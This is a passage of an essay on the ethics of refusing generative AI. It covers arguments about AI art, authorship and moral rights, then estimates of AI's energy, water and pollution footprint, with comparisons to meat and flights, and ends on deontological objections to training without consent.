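Chiang's objection to AI art rests on a different idea from Cave's. Chiang (2024) argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* that art results from making a great many choices. The author of a ten-thousand-word story makes something like ten thousand choices, whereas someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which is bland, or copy one writer, which is derivative. Chiang also thinks that a work of art, like any use of language, is an act of communication.

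1. Art is something that a person communicates to an audience.
2. Nobody communicates anything without intending to.
3. A model intends nothing, and a person who types a short prompt has decided very little of what comes out.
4. So most of what is in a generated work communicates nothing from anyone.

ChatGPT can easily produce the words "I am happy to see you" without being happy to see you, while a dog can be happy to see you and show it without words. Chiang concludes that generative AI is "fundamentally dehumanizing" because it treats people as less than "creators and apprehenders of meaning".

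Photography is a test of Chiang's argument about choices. To its first critics, a photographer seemed only to point a box and wait. Chiang answers that photographers turned out to have an enormous number of choices, which is why a professional's pictures look different from an amateur's, and that a text prompt has no room for so many. But he makes an exception for the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images, repeatedly revising his instructions, to get the 20 he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang thinks someone who works with such fine control deserves to be called an artist. His remaining objection is that companies have no commercial reason to build tools for people like Miller. That objection depends on which tools are available, and it has weakened because people can now repaint one corner of a generated picture or make a generator follow their own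 drawing.

The number of choices behind a work isn't a very good measure of whether it is art. A haiku has only seventeen syllables, and Marcel Duchamp's best-known work is a urinal he bought in a shop. In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024), the journalist Matteo Wong replied to Chiang that AI art is real but not revolutionary. He thinks artists and writers have good reason to be outraged, but that their arguments don't always help them.

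The part about communication is harder to dismiss. In 2024 Google withdrew an advertisement in which a father uses its chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. The girl's own letter would probably have been no better than thousands of others, as Chiang says, but it would have come from her. Machine-written wedding vows make people wince for the same reason. Chiang also notes that nobody minds a shop-bought greeting card, because the recipient can see that the sender didn't compose it. We would feel dishonest copying out the verse by hand and passing it off as ours. Much of the wrong, then, is letting people think that somebody meant the words. If the novelist tells her readers what the model wrote, she deceives nobody, though they may well care less about the book.

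In *Issue #332*, Cave (2025) describes a film that his friend Andrew Dominik, a film director, sent him for the fortieth anniversary of Cave's song "Tupelo", which is about the birth of Elvis Presley. Dominik had used AI to animate archive photographs. Cave did not want to watch the film, then found it moving and entirely original, and says that his view of AI "as an artistic device" softened. He still has concerns about writers who use ChatGPT for their creative work and about services that generate songs with no artistic process at all. These opinions fit together quite well if what matters is communication, because Dominik used the pictures to tell a friend something about a song.

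Defenders of generators often cite disabled artists as their first example. Suppose that Ana, a painter with motor neurone disease, can no longer hold a brush. She describes a scene to a generator, rejects forty attempts, and corrects the light in the forty-first until it looks as she imagined it. Aylsworth and Castro compare two cases of dictation. John Milton, who was blind, dictated *Paradise Lost*, and nobody doubts that he wrote it. But when a student called Ray takes down an essay that his friend Rosa dictates, Ray hasn't written it, although every word is in his handwriting. The author is the person who decides on the words. Ana is in Milton's position to the extent that she made the decisions about her picture. Henri Matisse worked in much the same way after an operation in 1941 left him largely confined to a wheelchair or bed. He cut shapes out of painted paper and told assistants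 where to pin them.

If Ana takes the first picture the generator produces, she is closer to Ray. Her illness doesn't change that, but it gives her a much better reason than most people have for wanting the tool. Her case is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a person can't express herself through a generator. It won't settle the matter for someone who thinks companies stole the training data, because a generator trained with permission could also meet Ana's need.

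The painter who uses a generator only for sketches may be a harder case than she first appears. She asks for twenty compositions, chooses one and spends a month painting it in oils. Artists have long used machines as aids. Eugène Delacroix drew from photographs of nude models, and Charles Baudelaire, who revered Delacroix and detested photography, accepted photography as a humble servant of the arts, as shorthand is of literature. He was angry that it was trespassing on the imagination. By Baudelaire's standard, a painter could let software fill in a brick wall with a clear conscience, but she should compose the picture herself. Chiang would probably object to both uses, since he thinks the small choices matter as much as the large ones.

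### A maker's personality

Many people feel that a novel or a drawing still belongs to its maker even after she has sold it. The argument from personality is roughly that a work expresses who its maker is and people keep a claim over what expresses them, so others wrong the maker if they distort or counterfeit the work.

Kant defended something like this in a 1785 essay on pirated books. He thought a book is a speech that the author makes to the public through a publisher, so a pirate makes the author speak without his permission. On this view, Cave would have a good complaint against anyone who released ChatGPT's lyrics under his name. But the argument doesn't help illustrators, because Kant regarded pictures and statues as mere things, which their owners could copy and sell as they liked. He also saw nothing wrong with reworking someone else's book and publishing the result under one's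 own name, which is rather like what a chatbot user does.

G. W. F. Hegel, writing in 1821, is more useful to the artists. He thought that people make their will real in the world through what they own and produce. On his view, you can sell particular works or some hours of your labour, but selling all your time and everything you would ever make would mean handing over your personality. This comes close to novelists' unease about a model trained on their complete works that can now write in their manner. But copying everything a novelist has written so far does not take away her ability to write more. The worry fits better where a contract lets a film studio use the model in her place from then on.

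The law has a version of this idea, called moral rights, which belong to the author and survive the sale of the copyright. Since 1928 the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright, has recognised an author's right to claim authorship and to object to changes that would harm her honour or reputation. In 1982 a Toronto judge made a shopping centre remove Christmas ribbons from the necks of sculpted geese it had bought from the artist Michael Snow, because the ribbons made him look ridiculous. Moral rights would clearly cover the racist versions that trolls made of Sarah Andersen's comics, but they apply only to an author's own works and do not protect her style.

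*Inside the history of ChatGPT’s viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes how, in March 2025, many people used ChatGPT to turn their photographs into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki helped to found. OpenAI said that its new tool would refuse requests for the style of a living artist but would permit "broader studio styles". That distinction is weak in this case because Miyazaki, who was alive and aged 84, had largely created the studio's style.

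Critics of the craze for AI imitations of Studio Ghibli's style quoted Hayao Miyazaki's remark that AI animation was "an insult to life itself". He made the remark in 2016 about a different use of AI. Loveridge (2016), in *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*, reports that he was watching a demonstration by a Japanese company, Dwango, whose program had learned to make a human figure move forward quickly without any concept of pain. The figure writhed as it pulled itself along by its head, and the presenter suggested using it for zombies. Miyazaki said that it made him think of a disabled friend whose arm is so stiff that he struggles to high-five, and that whoever made this had "no idea what pain is". The Decoder's *Studio Ghibli founder Hayao Miyazaki's viral AI criticism lacks crucial context* adds that neither Miyazaki nor the studio had commented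 publicly on the imitations.

He also said in 2016 that he would never wish to use the technology in his own work, so he probably disliked the cat. But his complaint was that people had made an image of a suffering body without thinking about anyone who suffers, which human animators can also do when they draw by hand.

Whether the imitations demeaned him is less clear than either side supposed. Fans have drawn Ghibli characters for decades, mostly out of love, and the man in Germany seems to have felt the same. The illustrator Karla Ortiz made a stronger objection. According to O'Brien and Parvini, she said OpenAI was using the studio's name and reputation to promote its products, and called this an insult. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture. Using someone's good name to sell a product without asking is a wrong that advertisers could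 commit long before generative AI existed.

### Expression as raw material

Leo complains that humanity's masterpieces, from paintings to novels and symphonies, are becoming "mere training grounds for machines". The writer Heather Bryant, quoted in *On being human and "creative"*, says that what generative AI creates "is not any one person's creative expression" and could not exist without the work that companies took from others. Remarks like these usually rest on a Kantian argument.

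1. Nobody should treat other people merely as a means to an end.
2. When people write, paint or sing, they express themselves.
3. AI companies process what people express as interchangeable data, with no regard for who made it or why.
4. So AI companies treat those people merely as a means.

Kant's rule protects people, but the data consists of things people have made. Publishers pulp unsold novels and scholars count the adjectives in Keats without insulting the writers. We also use people as a means every day, when we buy a sandwich for instance, and this is fine so long as they have agreed. Scraping looks disrespectful because companies did not ask, and carried on after many artists had said no. This complaint is serious, but it repeats the one about consent, and it would not apply to a company that asked.

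Leo can't be relying on consent, because most of the masterpieces he has in mind are by people who died centuries ago. He seems to be concerned with what happens to our respect for Bach when we think of him as input. The word "mere" is important, since students of harmony also train on Bach's chorales, and this honours him because they attend to what he did. When a program scrapes the web, nobody attends to the works it collects. Goetze mentions LAION-5B, a dataset that pairs nearly five billion images with descriptions, and its makers cannot have looked at more than a tiny fraction of them. Even so, an engineer can train a model on the *St Matthew Passion* and still be moved to tears by a performance of it. Leo has a point if treating the music as input stops her from being moved.

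Sampling is the hard case for this argument, because musicians who sample other people's records literally use them as raw material. *AI Art is Theft* makes a similar point about a lawsuit that accuses image generators of making collages out of existing pictures, arguing that if this were enough to condemn them, it would condemn collage as well. The drummer Clyde Stubblefield played a short break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", and hip-hop producers have looped it on hundreds of records. They chose it because they had listened closely and knew how good it was. Stubblefield said in 2011 that the sampling had not bothered him, but that he thought it disrespectful not to pay people for what you use; he objected to not being recognised as the break's maker.

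### Pictures with a label

Psychologists have tested how much people care about who made a work by showing the same work under different labels. In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed viewers a set of paintings, all AI-generated, and randomly labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created". Viewers rated the paintings labelled "human-created" higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, nothing in the paintings could explain the difference. In a second study, the gap in liking and beauty depended partly on how much effort people thought had gone into a painting and whether they saw a story in it.

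Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported a similar result for poetry in 2024. People who tried to tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a further experiment with 696 people, readers rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, whether or not it had. Readers who were not told who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones on most of the qualities they rated.

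Prejudice may not fully explain why people give AI pictures lower marks. Han van Meegeren painted a "Vermeer" that experts adored and a Rotterdam museum bought in the 1930s. When he confessed in 1945, the painting looked the same as before, but people were right to think less of it, because part of what they had admired was an achievement of Vermeer's that never happened. Someone who gives an AI picture a low mark for profundity may likewise be reasonably judging that nobody meant anything by it. Lower marks for beauty are harder to defend, because beauty is supposed to be in the picture itself.

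The experiments also don't show that the people who care about origins are right. If viewers marked a painting down on learning that a woman had made it, we would conclude that they were biased, not that women paint worse. We need an independent reason to think that the maker matters. The arguments from achievement and communication supply one, but the scores don't strengthen those arguments. Some viewers may also be expressing disapproval of AI companies when they say they dislike a picture. Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* describes a 2025 study by Ionela Bara and colleagues of how the moral stigma of using machines in art affects judgements of beauty.

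The bias matters most to honest artists. A painter who uses a generator for her sketches will get less credit if she admits it, even for the month she spent painting, so she has a motive to say nothing. Once enough people say nothing, viewers begin to suspect everybody, including painters who have never used a generator. Labels would help human artists a good deal, but only if most people told the truth when it put them at a disadvantage.

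### Mathematicians and understanding

Mathematicians have had a version of this argument, and it is useful because nobody can call the machines' work bland. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that AI companies are harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

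This avoids Goetze's trap, since it would be absurd to deny that a correct proof found by a machine is mathematics. The thought also has some historical support. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries, and their attempts helped create a large part of modern number theory. A correct but baffling proof in 1700 would have given them the answer but perhaps not the theory. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, many mathematicians were disappointed, because checking well over a thousand cases did not explain why the theorem was true.

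The comparison between mathematics and art is closest for the people who do the work. Nobody can understand a theorem for you, just as nobody can take Aylsworth and Castro's student through her own doubts about eating meat by handing her an essay. But a mathematician who studies a machine's proof may understand more than she would have on her own if the machine explains it well, much as chess players have learned from machines. So the medallists object mostly to what companies are aiming at, which the companies could change.

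The argument is weaker for everyone else. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true does not much care who understands it, and a theorem that came from a machine is no less true. Someone who wants a nice drawing of his cat is in the same position. But a reader who opens a novel to find out how the world looks to another person can't get that from a machine, however well it writes.

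## Energy, water and pollution: what generative AI uses and when that is wrong

Every request to a generative model uses electricity, and more than half of the world's electricity comes from burning fossil fuels. People who refuse AI on environmental grounds object to the emissions, to the water used to cool the machines, and to the fumes and noise that some data centres inflict on their neighbours. A company could resolve every complaint about consent, pay and artistic dignity without changing any of this. But the environmental objection depends far more than the others on how large the effects are, and published figures for what sounds like the same quantity can differ a hundredfold.

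### Where the figures come from

The basic unit is the watt-hour, the electricity that a 10-watt light bulb uses in six minutes. A kilowatt-hour is a thousand watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. Researchers work out the footprint of an AI service roughly like this:

- Energy = requests × energy per request × building overhead, plus the energy for training.
- Emissions = energy × the carbon intensity of the electricity.
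- Water = energy × the litres that the data centre and the power station use per kilowatt-hour.

Companies can meter the energy each request uses, but outsiders have to estimate it from the length and speed of the answers and a guess at the size of a model whose details are secret. A building overhead of 1.2 means the data centre draws 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every one that reaches its computers, with the extra 0.2 going to cooling and other losses.

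A model is trained once, so the training energy behind each request depends on how many requests the model answers. De Fine Licht puts the training of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about 50 gigawatt-hours (50 million kilowatt-hours) and equates this to a year's electricity for 2,000 American households. At the official average of 863 kilowatt-hours a month, it is nearer 4,800 households. If OpenAI had used that model to answer a billion messages a day for a year, training would have added about 0.14 watt-hours to each. Developing a model also takes computing beyond the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that the final run made up less than a quarter of what three developers spent on computing for research and development, and that the rest went on experiments and unreleased models.

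Carbon intensity is the weight of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It averages about 341 grams in the United States, or 384 including steps such as extracting the fuel. It is about 35 grams in Sweden and 589 in coal-dependent Poland, so the same request can cause about seventeen times as much warming in Poland as in Sweden.

Water evaporates in the cooling towers of many data centres and at power stations that boil it to drive turbines. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, for the median text prompt to its assistant Gemini. This figure counts only water used at the data centre. In 2024 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that generating electricity for American data centres consumes about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, which would add roughly another millilitre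 to each prompt.

### Why published figures disagree

Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published energy estimates from 13 sources and recorded what each one included. Even after Bahi adjusted for parts of the system that some estimates left out, the figures for a short chat answer ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 watt-hours. The lowest was for a small open model, and the highest was a 2023 calculation based on early guesses. Five estimates for the standard ChatGPT or Gemini model, or a similar large commercial service, were between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The often-repeated figure of 3 watt-hours is therefore about ten times too high for a short answer today.

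Energy estimates also depend on what researchers count. Google's figure for the median prompt is 0.24 watt-hours, of which active chips account for 58% and idle machines for 10%. When Google counted only the active chips, and only in its more efficient data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 watt-hours.

Most of the remaining spread comes from what the user asks for. Bahi's reference values are medians of the most comparable estimates.

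| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer from a model that reasons at length first | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

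The figures in the lower half of the table are much less certain than those in the top half. Nobody has published measurements for the leading commercial video models, and nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modelling study. The figure for an agent task rests on the records of one person, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, he reports his own use of Claude Code, a program that writes and tests software by itself. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2026, he typed 1,138 instructions, which set off more than 14,000 runs of the model. His typical session used about 600 watt-hours. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, had put a typical session at about 41 watt-hours, but Hausfather's sessions involved several times as many steps and about seventeen times as much text.

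An agent uses so much energy mainly because it sends the whole conversation back to the model each time it opens a file or runs a test. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. About 95% of the tokens were earlier text that the system had stored and read again. For every token the model wrote, it reread about 260.

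Rereading stored text uses less energy than reading it for the first time, but no AI company has disclosed how much less. Vartziotis and colleagues ran the same records through two estimators. EcoLogits, an existing tool, counts only what the model writes and gave about 10 kilowatt-hours. Their own method, which also counts the rereading, gave about 250. Neither estimator has been checked against metered energy use for conversations this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues concede that their figures are towards the high end of the plausible range. They also estimate that up to 60% of the energy would have been saved if users had started a fresh conversation for each task.

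### Two users and a flight

Suppose Martin asks a chatbot 30 short questions a day, or 10,950 a year. At 0.34 watt-hours each, they use 3.7 kilowatt-hours, which emits about 1.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide on the average American grid. Ostrovsky's higher figure of 0.6 watt-hours, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, gives 2.2 kilograms.

Hausfather's coding agents used about 170 kilowatt-hours over eight weeks, with a plausible range of 70 to 330. A year at that rate would use 1,100 kilowatt-hours, a tenth of an average American household's electricity, and emit about 370 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Vartziotis and colleagues reach almost the same annual total for their engineer, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Hausfather's agents processed more than three times as many tokens in less time, so Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate of the energy per token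 is nearly five times higher.

The meat figures below use the global averages that Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek published in 2018.

| Activity | Greenhouse gas emissions |
|---|---|
| 30 short prompts a day for a year | 1.3 kg |
| One portion of chicken (150 g) | 1.5 kg |
| One portion of beef (150 g) | 5 kg from a dairy herd, 15 kg from a beef herd |
| A year of heavy use of coding agents | 370 kg (150–730 kg) |
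| Economy return flight, San Francisco to New York | About 740 kg, more with contrails |

Martin's year of questions is about as bad for the climate as one chicken dinner. Even on the higher estimate, he would have to keep asking at that rate for more than three centuries to match the flight. If he gives up chatbots for the climate but orders the steak, he will probably increase his emissions. Hausfather's habit does much more harm, equal to half a flight or between 25 and 75 beef dinners.

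The water comparison is similar. Couch quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate of 2 millilitres per prompt, against the 1,600 litres a day that an average American uses. At that rate, Martin's year of use would take 22 litres, which is what the average American uses in twenty minutes. At the rates above for data centres and power stations, Hausfather's year of use would take about 6,000 litres, or roughly four days of the average American's use.

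### How the total grows

These numbers are small, but data centres' total electricity use is growing fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. It projected that they would use 950 by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. By November it expected about 1,000, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). Data centres also handle email, banking and films, but AI accounts for most of the growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

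Short chats account for little of the electricity that data centres use. The IEA calculates that if AI text answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Bahi estimates that a billion short answers a day need about 14 megawatts of continuous power, a tiny fraction of what one large power station produces. But if a billion people each gave coding agents ten tasks a day, the agents would need about 63 gigawatts, close to the average combined draw of all the world's data centres in 2026. The environmental case is therefore much stronger against agents, video and the training of ever larger models than against short text questions.

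Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' carbon emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Because their electricity use would double over the same period, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by about 15%. The agency expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, coal nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70% for data centres in the European Union. Data centres would emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the emissions from the world's electricity.

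Some critics think the footprint is already much bigger. Kolasi and Damiani (2026), in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, attribute about 1.2% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 to AI, which they say is more than five times what others had reported. That would be over 600 million tonnes, well above the IEA's figure for all data centres combined in 2035, so the two estimates probably cover different things.

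Forecasts also depend on whether the boom lasts. Ostrovsky notes that, on present trends, American AI data centres alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, nearly as much as all American industry. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies an average of about 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres. *Why No AI?* says that the largest planned data centre in Texas would use as much energy as 14 million homes. That would be about 145 terawatt-hours a year, or 30% of what the world's data centres used in 2025, but developers announce many projects that they never build.

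### The people next door

Most of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on strangers, many of them not yet born, but nitrogen dioxide aggravates respiratory disease in people who live near its source. Ostrovsky describes how Elon Musk's company xAI hurriedly assembled gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power a data centre in Memphis where it trained its model Grok 4. In an analysis for *TIME*, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighbourhoods near the site after the turbines arrived.

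This is the easiest environmental complaint to defend. The company knew who its neighbours were, they hadn't agreed to breathe the fumes, and it could have fitted pollution controls or waited for a connection to the grid. A hospital that ran its generators the same way would also wrong the people next door, so the complaint doesn't depend on thinking AI is useless. But it concerns one site, and many data centres draw their power from the grid and stand far from any town. The IEA expects data centres to have between 15 and 27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States, though developers had begun clearing land or building on only about a fifth of the US projects.

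The effect of using water also depends on the place, because a litre matters more in a drought. Bloomberg found in 2025 that about two thirds of American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in places already short of water. In 2024 a Chilean court partly revoked Google's permit for a data centre in a dry part of Santiago, over its effect on the local aquifer, and Google said it would start again with a design that used air cooling. Air cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity, so a company can draw less from the aquifer while causing more carbon emissions elsewhere. Nobody in Santiago can tell from Martin's figure of 22 litres whether a particular data centre will lower the water table.

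The evidence on household bills is mixed. If a utility has to build power stations and lines for a data centre, other customers may end up paying for them. If the utility has spare capacity, a large new customer shares the fixed costs and can bring prices down. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study which found that states where demand for electricity grew tended to have lower average prices. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame bad forecasts by the grid operator instead. Whatever the cause, regulators can require data centres to pay for the equipment they make necessary, which would largely remove this objection.

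On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, ten American states held 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents raised concerns about bills, water and air pollution. The votes show how unpopular data centres are with people who live near them, but someone could vote against one in her town and still use ChatGPT without contradicting herself, because her objection would be to the site. Building the same data centre in another state would meet that objection but do nothing for the climate.

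### Luxury emissions

Someone who objects to the emissions wherever they occur needs a more general argument, with something like these steps:

1. Greenhouse gas emissions harm people, most of whom had no say in them.
2. It is wrong to add to that harm when one could easily avoid it, unless the benefits are great enough to justify it.
3. People could easily avoid the emissions of generative AI, since almost everybody managed without it until 2022.
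4. The benefits of most uses do not justify the harm.
5. So most uses of generative AI are wrong.

The first step is secure. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every additional 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause about one extra death by 2100. If he is right, the emissions the IEA expects from data centres in 2035 would kill nearly 80,000 people. That figure assumes that the world does little to limit warming, and it covers all data centres rather than AI alone, but a tenth as many deaths would still be terrible. It is unclear how the second step applies to one user, whose share of the emissions is tiny.

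The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. The philosopher Henry Shue offered a way to think about it in 1993, when he distinguished subsistence emissions, such as methane from a poor farmer's rice field, from luxury emissions, such as carbon dioxide from a rich man's sports car. Shue thought it unfair to treat the two alike and ask the farmer to cut back so that the driver could carry on. People should give up luxuries before anyone has to give up necessities. The atmosphere can take only so much more carbon before warming becomes disastrous, so whatever the rich emit for fun leaves less for people who need to cook.

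Shue's distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions applies to uses, not machines, since the same electricity can run a ventilator or a patio heater. By this test, Hausfather's use of an agent to make games about axolotls with his daughter produces luxury emissions. A freelancer in Bangladesh who needs a chatbot to keep her clients is much closer to subsistence, and so perhaps is a blind man who uses one to read his post. Most office use falls somewhere between. A consultant could write her slides without AI, but it seems odd to class her use of it with running a yacht.

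The distinction also ranks emissions without forbidding any. If the rich should give up luxuries first, they should start with the biggest, and Martin's questions rank very low. Shue gives someone who refuses AI a good reason to object to a film studio that generates ten thousand clips and throws most of them away, but hardly any reason to object to Martin.

### Whether it is fair to single out AI

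De Fine Licht argues that if a university ought to ban chatbots because they use energy, it ought to give up many other things that use more, and would soon be unable to function. A person who refuses AI for the sake of the climate but flies abroad every summer is also inconsistent, but that shows only that he should stop flying too, not that he is wrong to refuse AI.

A better defence of singling out AI is that it is new and growing fast. It is easier not to build a gas power station than to close one, and one that opens in 2028 may well run until the 2060s. Cars and cattle emit far more, but people are trying to reduce those emissions, while data centres add a source that hardly existed a few years ago. These are good reasons for campaigners to focus on AI, but they concern the decisions of companies and planners, and they don't make Martin's 1.3 kilograms worse than anybody else's.

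Defenders sometimes say that AI is cleaner than people. De Fine Licht cites a finding that producing text or images with AI emits 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than having a person do the same task. Such comparisons usually count a share of the person's whole carbon footprint for the hours she spends on the task. But she still eats and heats her flat when a chatbot takes over the work, so a fairer comparison would count only the emissions she can avoid by not doing it. Hausfather's laptop draws about 50 watts, so if a short answer saves Martin an hour at a similar machine and he then turns it off, he saves about 150 times the energy used to produce the answer. He saves no energy if he spends the hour watching videos on it instead.

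### Efficiency and rebound

The most common reply to the environmental objection is that the technology is quickly becoming more efficient. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact* reports that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Skeptical Science reports that NVIDIA's chips can do roughly 150 times as many calculations per unit of energy as they could in 2016. If these gains continued and nothing else changed, the problem would disappear.

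Greater efficiency can increase total energy use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because engines that burned less coal were worth installing in more places. Economists call this a rebound effect. If the energy per answer falls tenfold and people respond by asking for thirty times as many answers, total consumption triples. In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue that technical efficiency alone can't be relied on to reduce AI's environmental harm, because the outcome also depends on business incentives, policy and social habits. They think both sides of the debate concentrate on AI's direct footprint and neglect these indirect effects.

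Efficiency gains have not reduced AI's total energy use so far. The energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, but AI-focused data centres still used 50% more electricity in 2025. Hausfather says that if efficiency were going to reduce AI's energy use, it would have done so by now.

The effect Jevons described does not always occur. Between 2010 and 2018, the computing done in the world's data centres grew more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose by only about 6% because efficiency improved almost as fast. Growth alone does not prove a rebound either. People use more AI partly because it has become cheaper and partly because it has become better, and only the first is a rebound from efficiency. The extra uses also benefit someone. Most of us would be pleased if lower costs let a hospital in Lagos afford a model that reads scans, even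 though consumption would rise.

Rebound effects are a reason to reject the excuse that nobody need worry about AI's emissions because engineers are taking care of them, but they do not show that the growth is bad. Engineers are making each answer cleaner, but it takes somebody else, such as a government with a carbon tax, to limit total emissions.

### Clean power and the emissions AI might save

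Bowman thinks that the argument from resources is weak because it depends on where the electricity comes from. He says that using electricity harms no one, and that if it all came from renewables, the objection about carbon would no longer apply. Estimates of emissions support him. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that the ten weeks of agent use they studied would emit about 147 kilograms on Poland's grid and less than 10 on Sweden's. Hausfather estimates that largely clean power would cut emissions by about 90%, and points out that we already know how to decarbonise data centres, but not yet aeroplanes.

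But a contract for clean power doesn't necessarily reduce emissions. Suppose a company buys the entire output of a nuclear reactor that used to supply a city. The company can report that it runs on clean electricity, while the city burns more gas to make up the difference. The company reduces emissions only if it adds new clean power, for example by paying for a wind farm that nobody else would have built or for the restart of a retired reactor. As long as some of the grid runs on coal, clean electricity that goes to a chatbot could have replaced coal instead. The same is true of electricity used by kettles, but AI's electricity use is planned to grow much faster.

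The American industry is becoming more dependent on non-renewable energy. Ostrovsky estimates that the non-renewable share of data centres' energy rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, against 57% for the American grid. Many planned data centres will generate their own power, and Skeptical Science reports that nearly three quarters of this would come from gas. Hausfather still hopes that rich and impatient companies might pay for transmission lines and new reactors that everyone will need. That would be a benefit, but companies can't take credit for it before it happens.

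The other hope is that AI will save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours) by 2035 if companies adopt them widely. That is 3% of the world's final energy consumption and several times what data centres use. The same report estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%, which might cancel the whole saving.

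The savings also come mostly from a different sort of AI. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, examined the industry's most prominent climate claims and found that most concerned "traditional" AI, such as programs that forecast demand on a grid. These systems use far less energy than consumer chatbots, and the evidence for their savings tended to be weak. The group is not neutral, but Ostrovsky, who is much less worried about AI's footprint, agrees that many of the likely savings would come from traditional systems, and adds that language models may help by speeding up research. Even large savings would not excuse wasting energy on other uses of AI, especially when someone else made the savings.

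Whether the objection to emissions holds therefore depends on the electricity system as a whole rather than on any one company's supplier. Clean power would not help an aquifer in Santiago unless the company also changed how it cooled its machines. Nor would it clean up the mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Philippines that de Fine Licht links to polluted soil and water, though that complaint applies equally to the metals in phones and electric cars. Some users can already avoid nearly all of these objections. Someone in Stockholm who already owns a laptop can run a small open model on it at any hour with almost no effect on the climate.

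## Uses held to be wrong whatever good they do

Someone who refuses to use chatbots because of their emissions ought to reconsider on learning that a year of short questions warms the planet about as much as a chicken dinner. Other people's objections are consequence-insensitive, meaning that they would keep them even if the technology proved safe and beneficial. Most people have a few convictions of this kind, though holding them can look like stubbornness. People who oppose torture, for example, usually oppose it whether or not it works.

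### How a constraint works

Philosophers often explain constraints with a pair of stories. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people think she may do so. In the other, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five people who are dying. Almost everyone condemns that, although the numbers are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* sets out one explanation, that nobody may use another person's body, labour or talents without consent as the means to a good end. The bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty, but the surgeon needs the patient's organs to save anyone.

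This helps to explain why many artists resent training more than competition. An illustrator who loses clients to a generator that wasn't trained on her pictures is like the man on the side track, since the generator would be just as good without her. If her pictures are in the training data, she is more like the patient. The developers didn't need her pictures in particular, but the surgeon didn't need that particular patient either. The comparison doesn't prove that training requires consent, but it shows why, if consent is required, benefits to other people are not enough to justify training without it.

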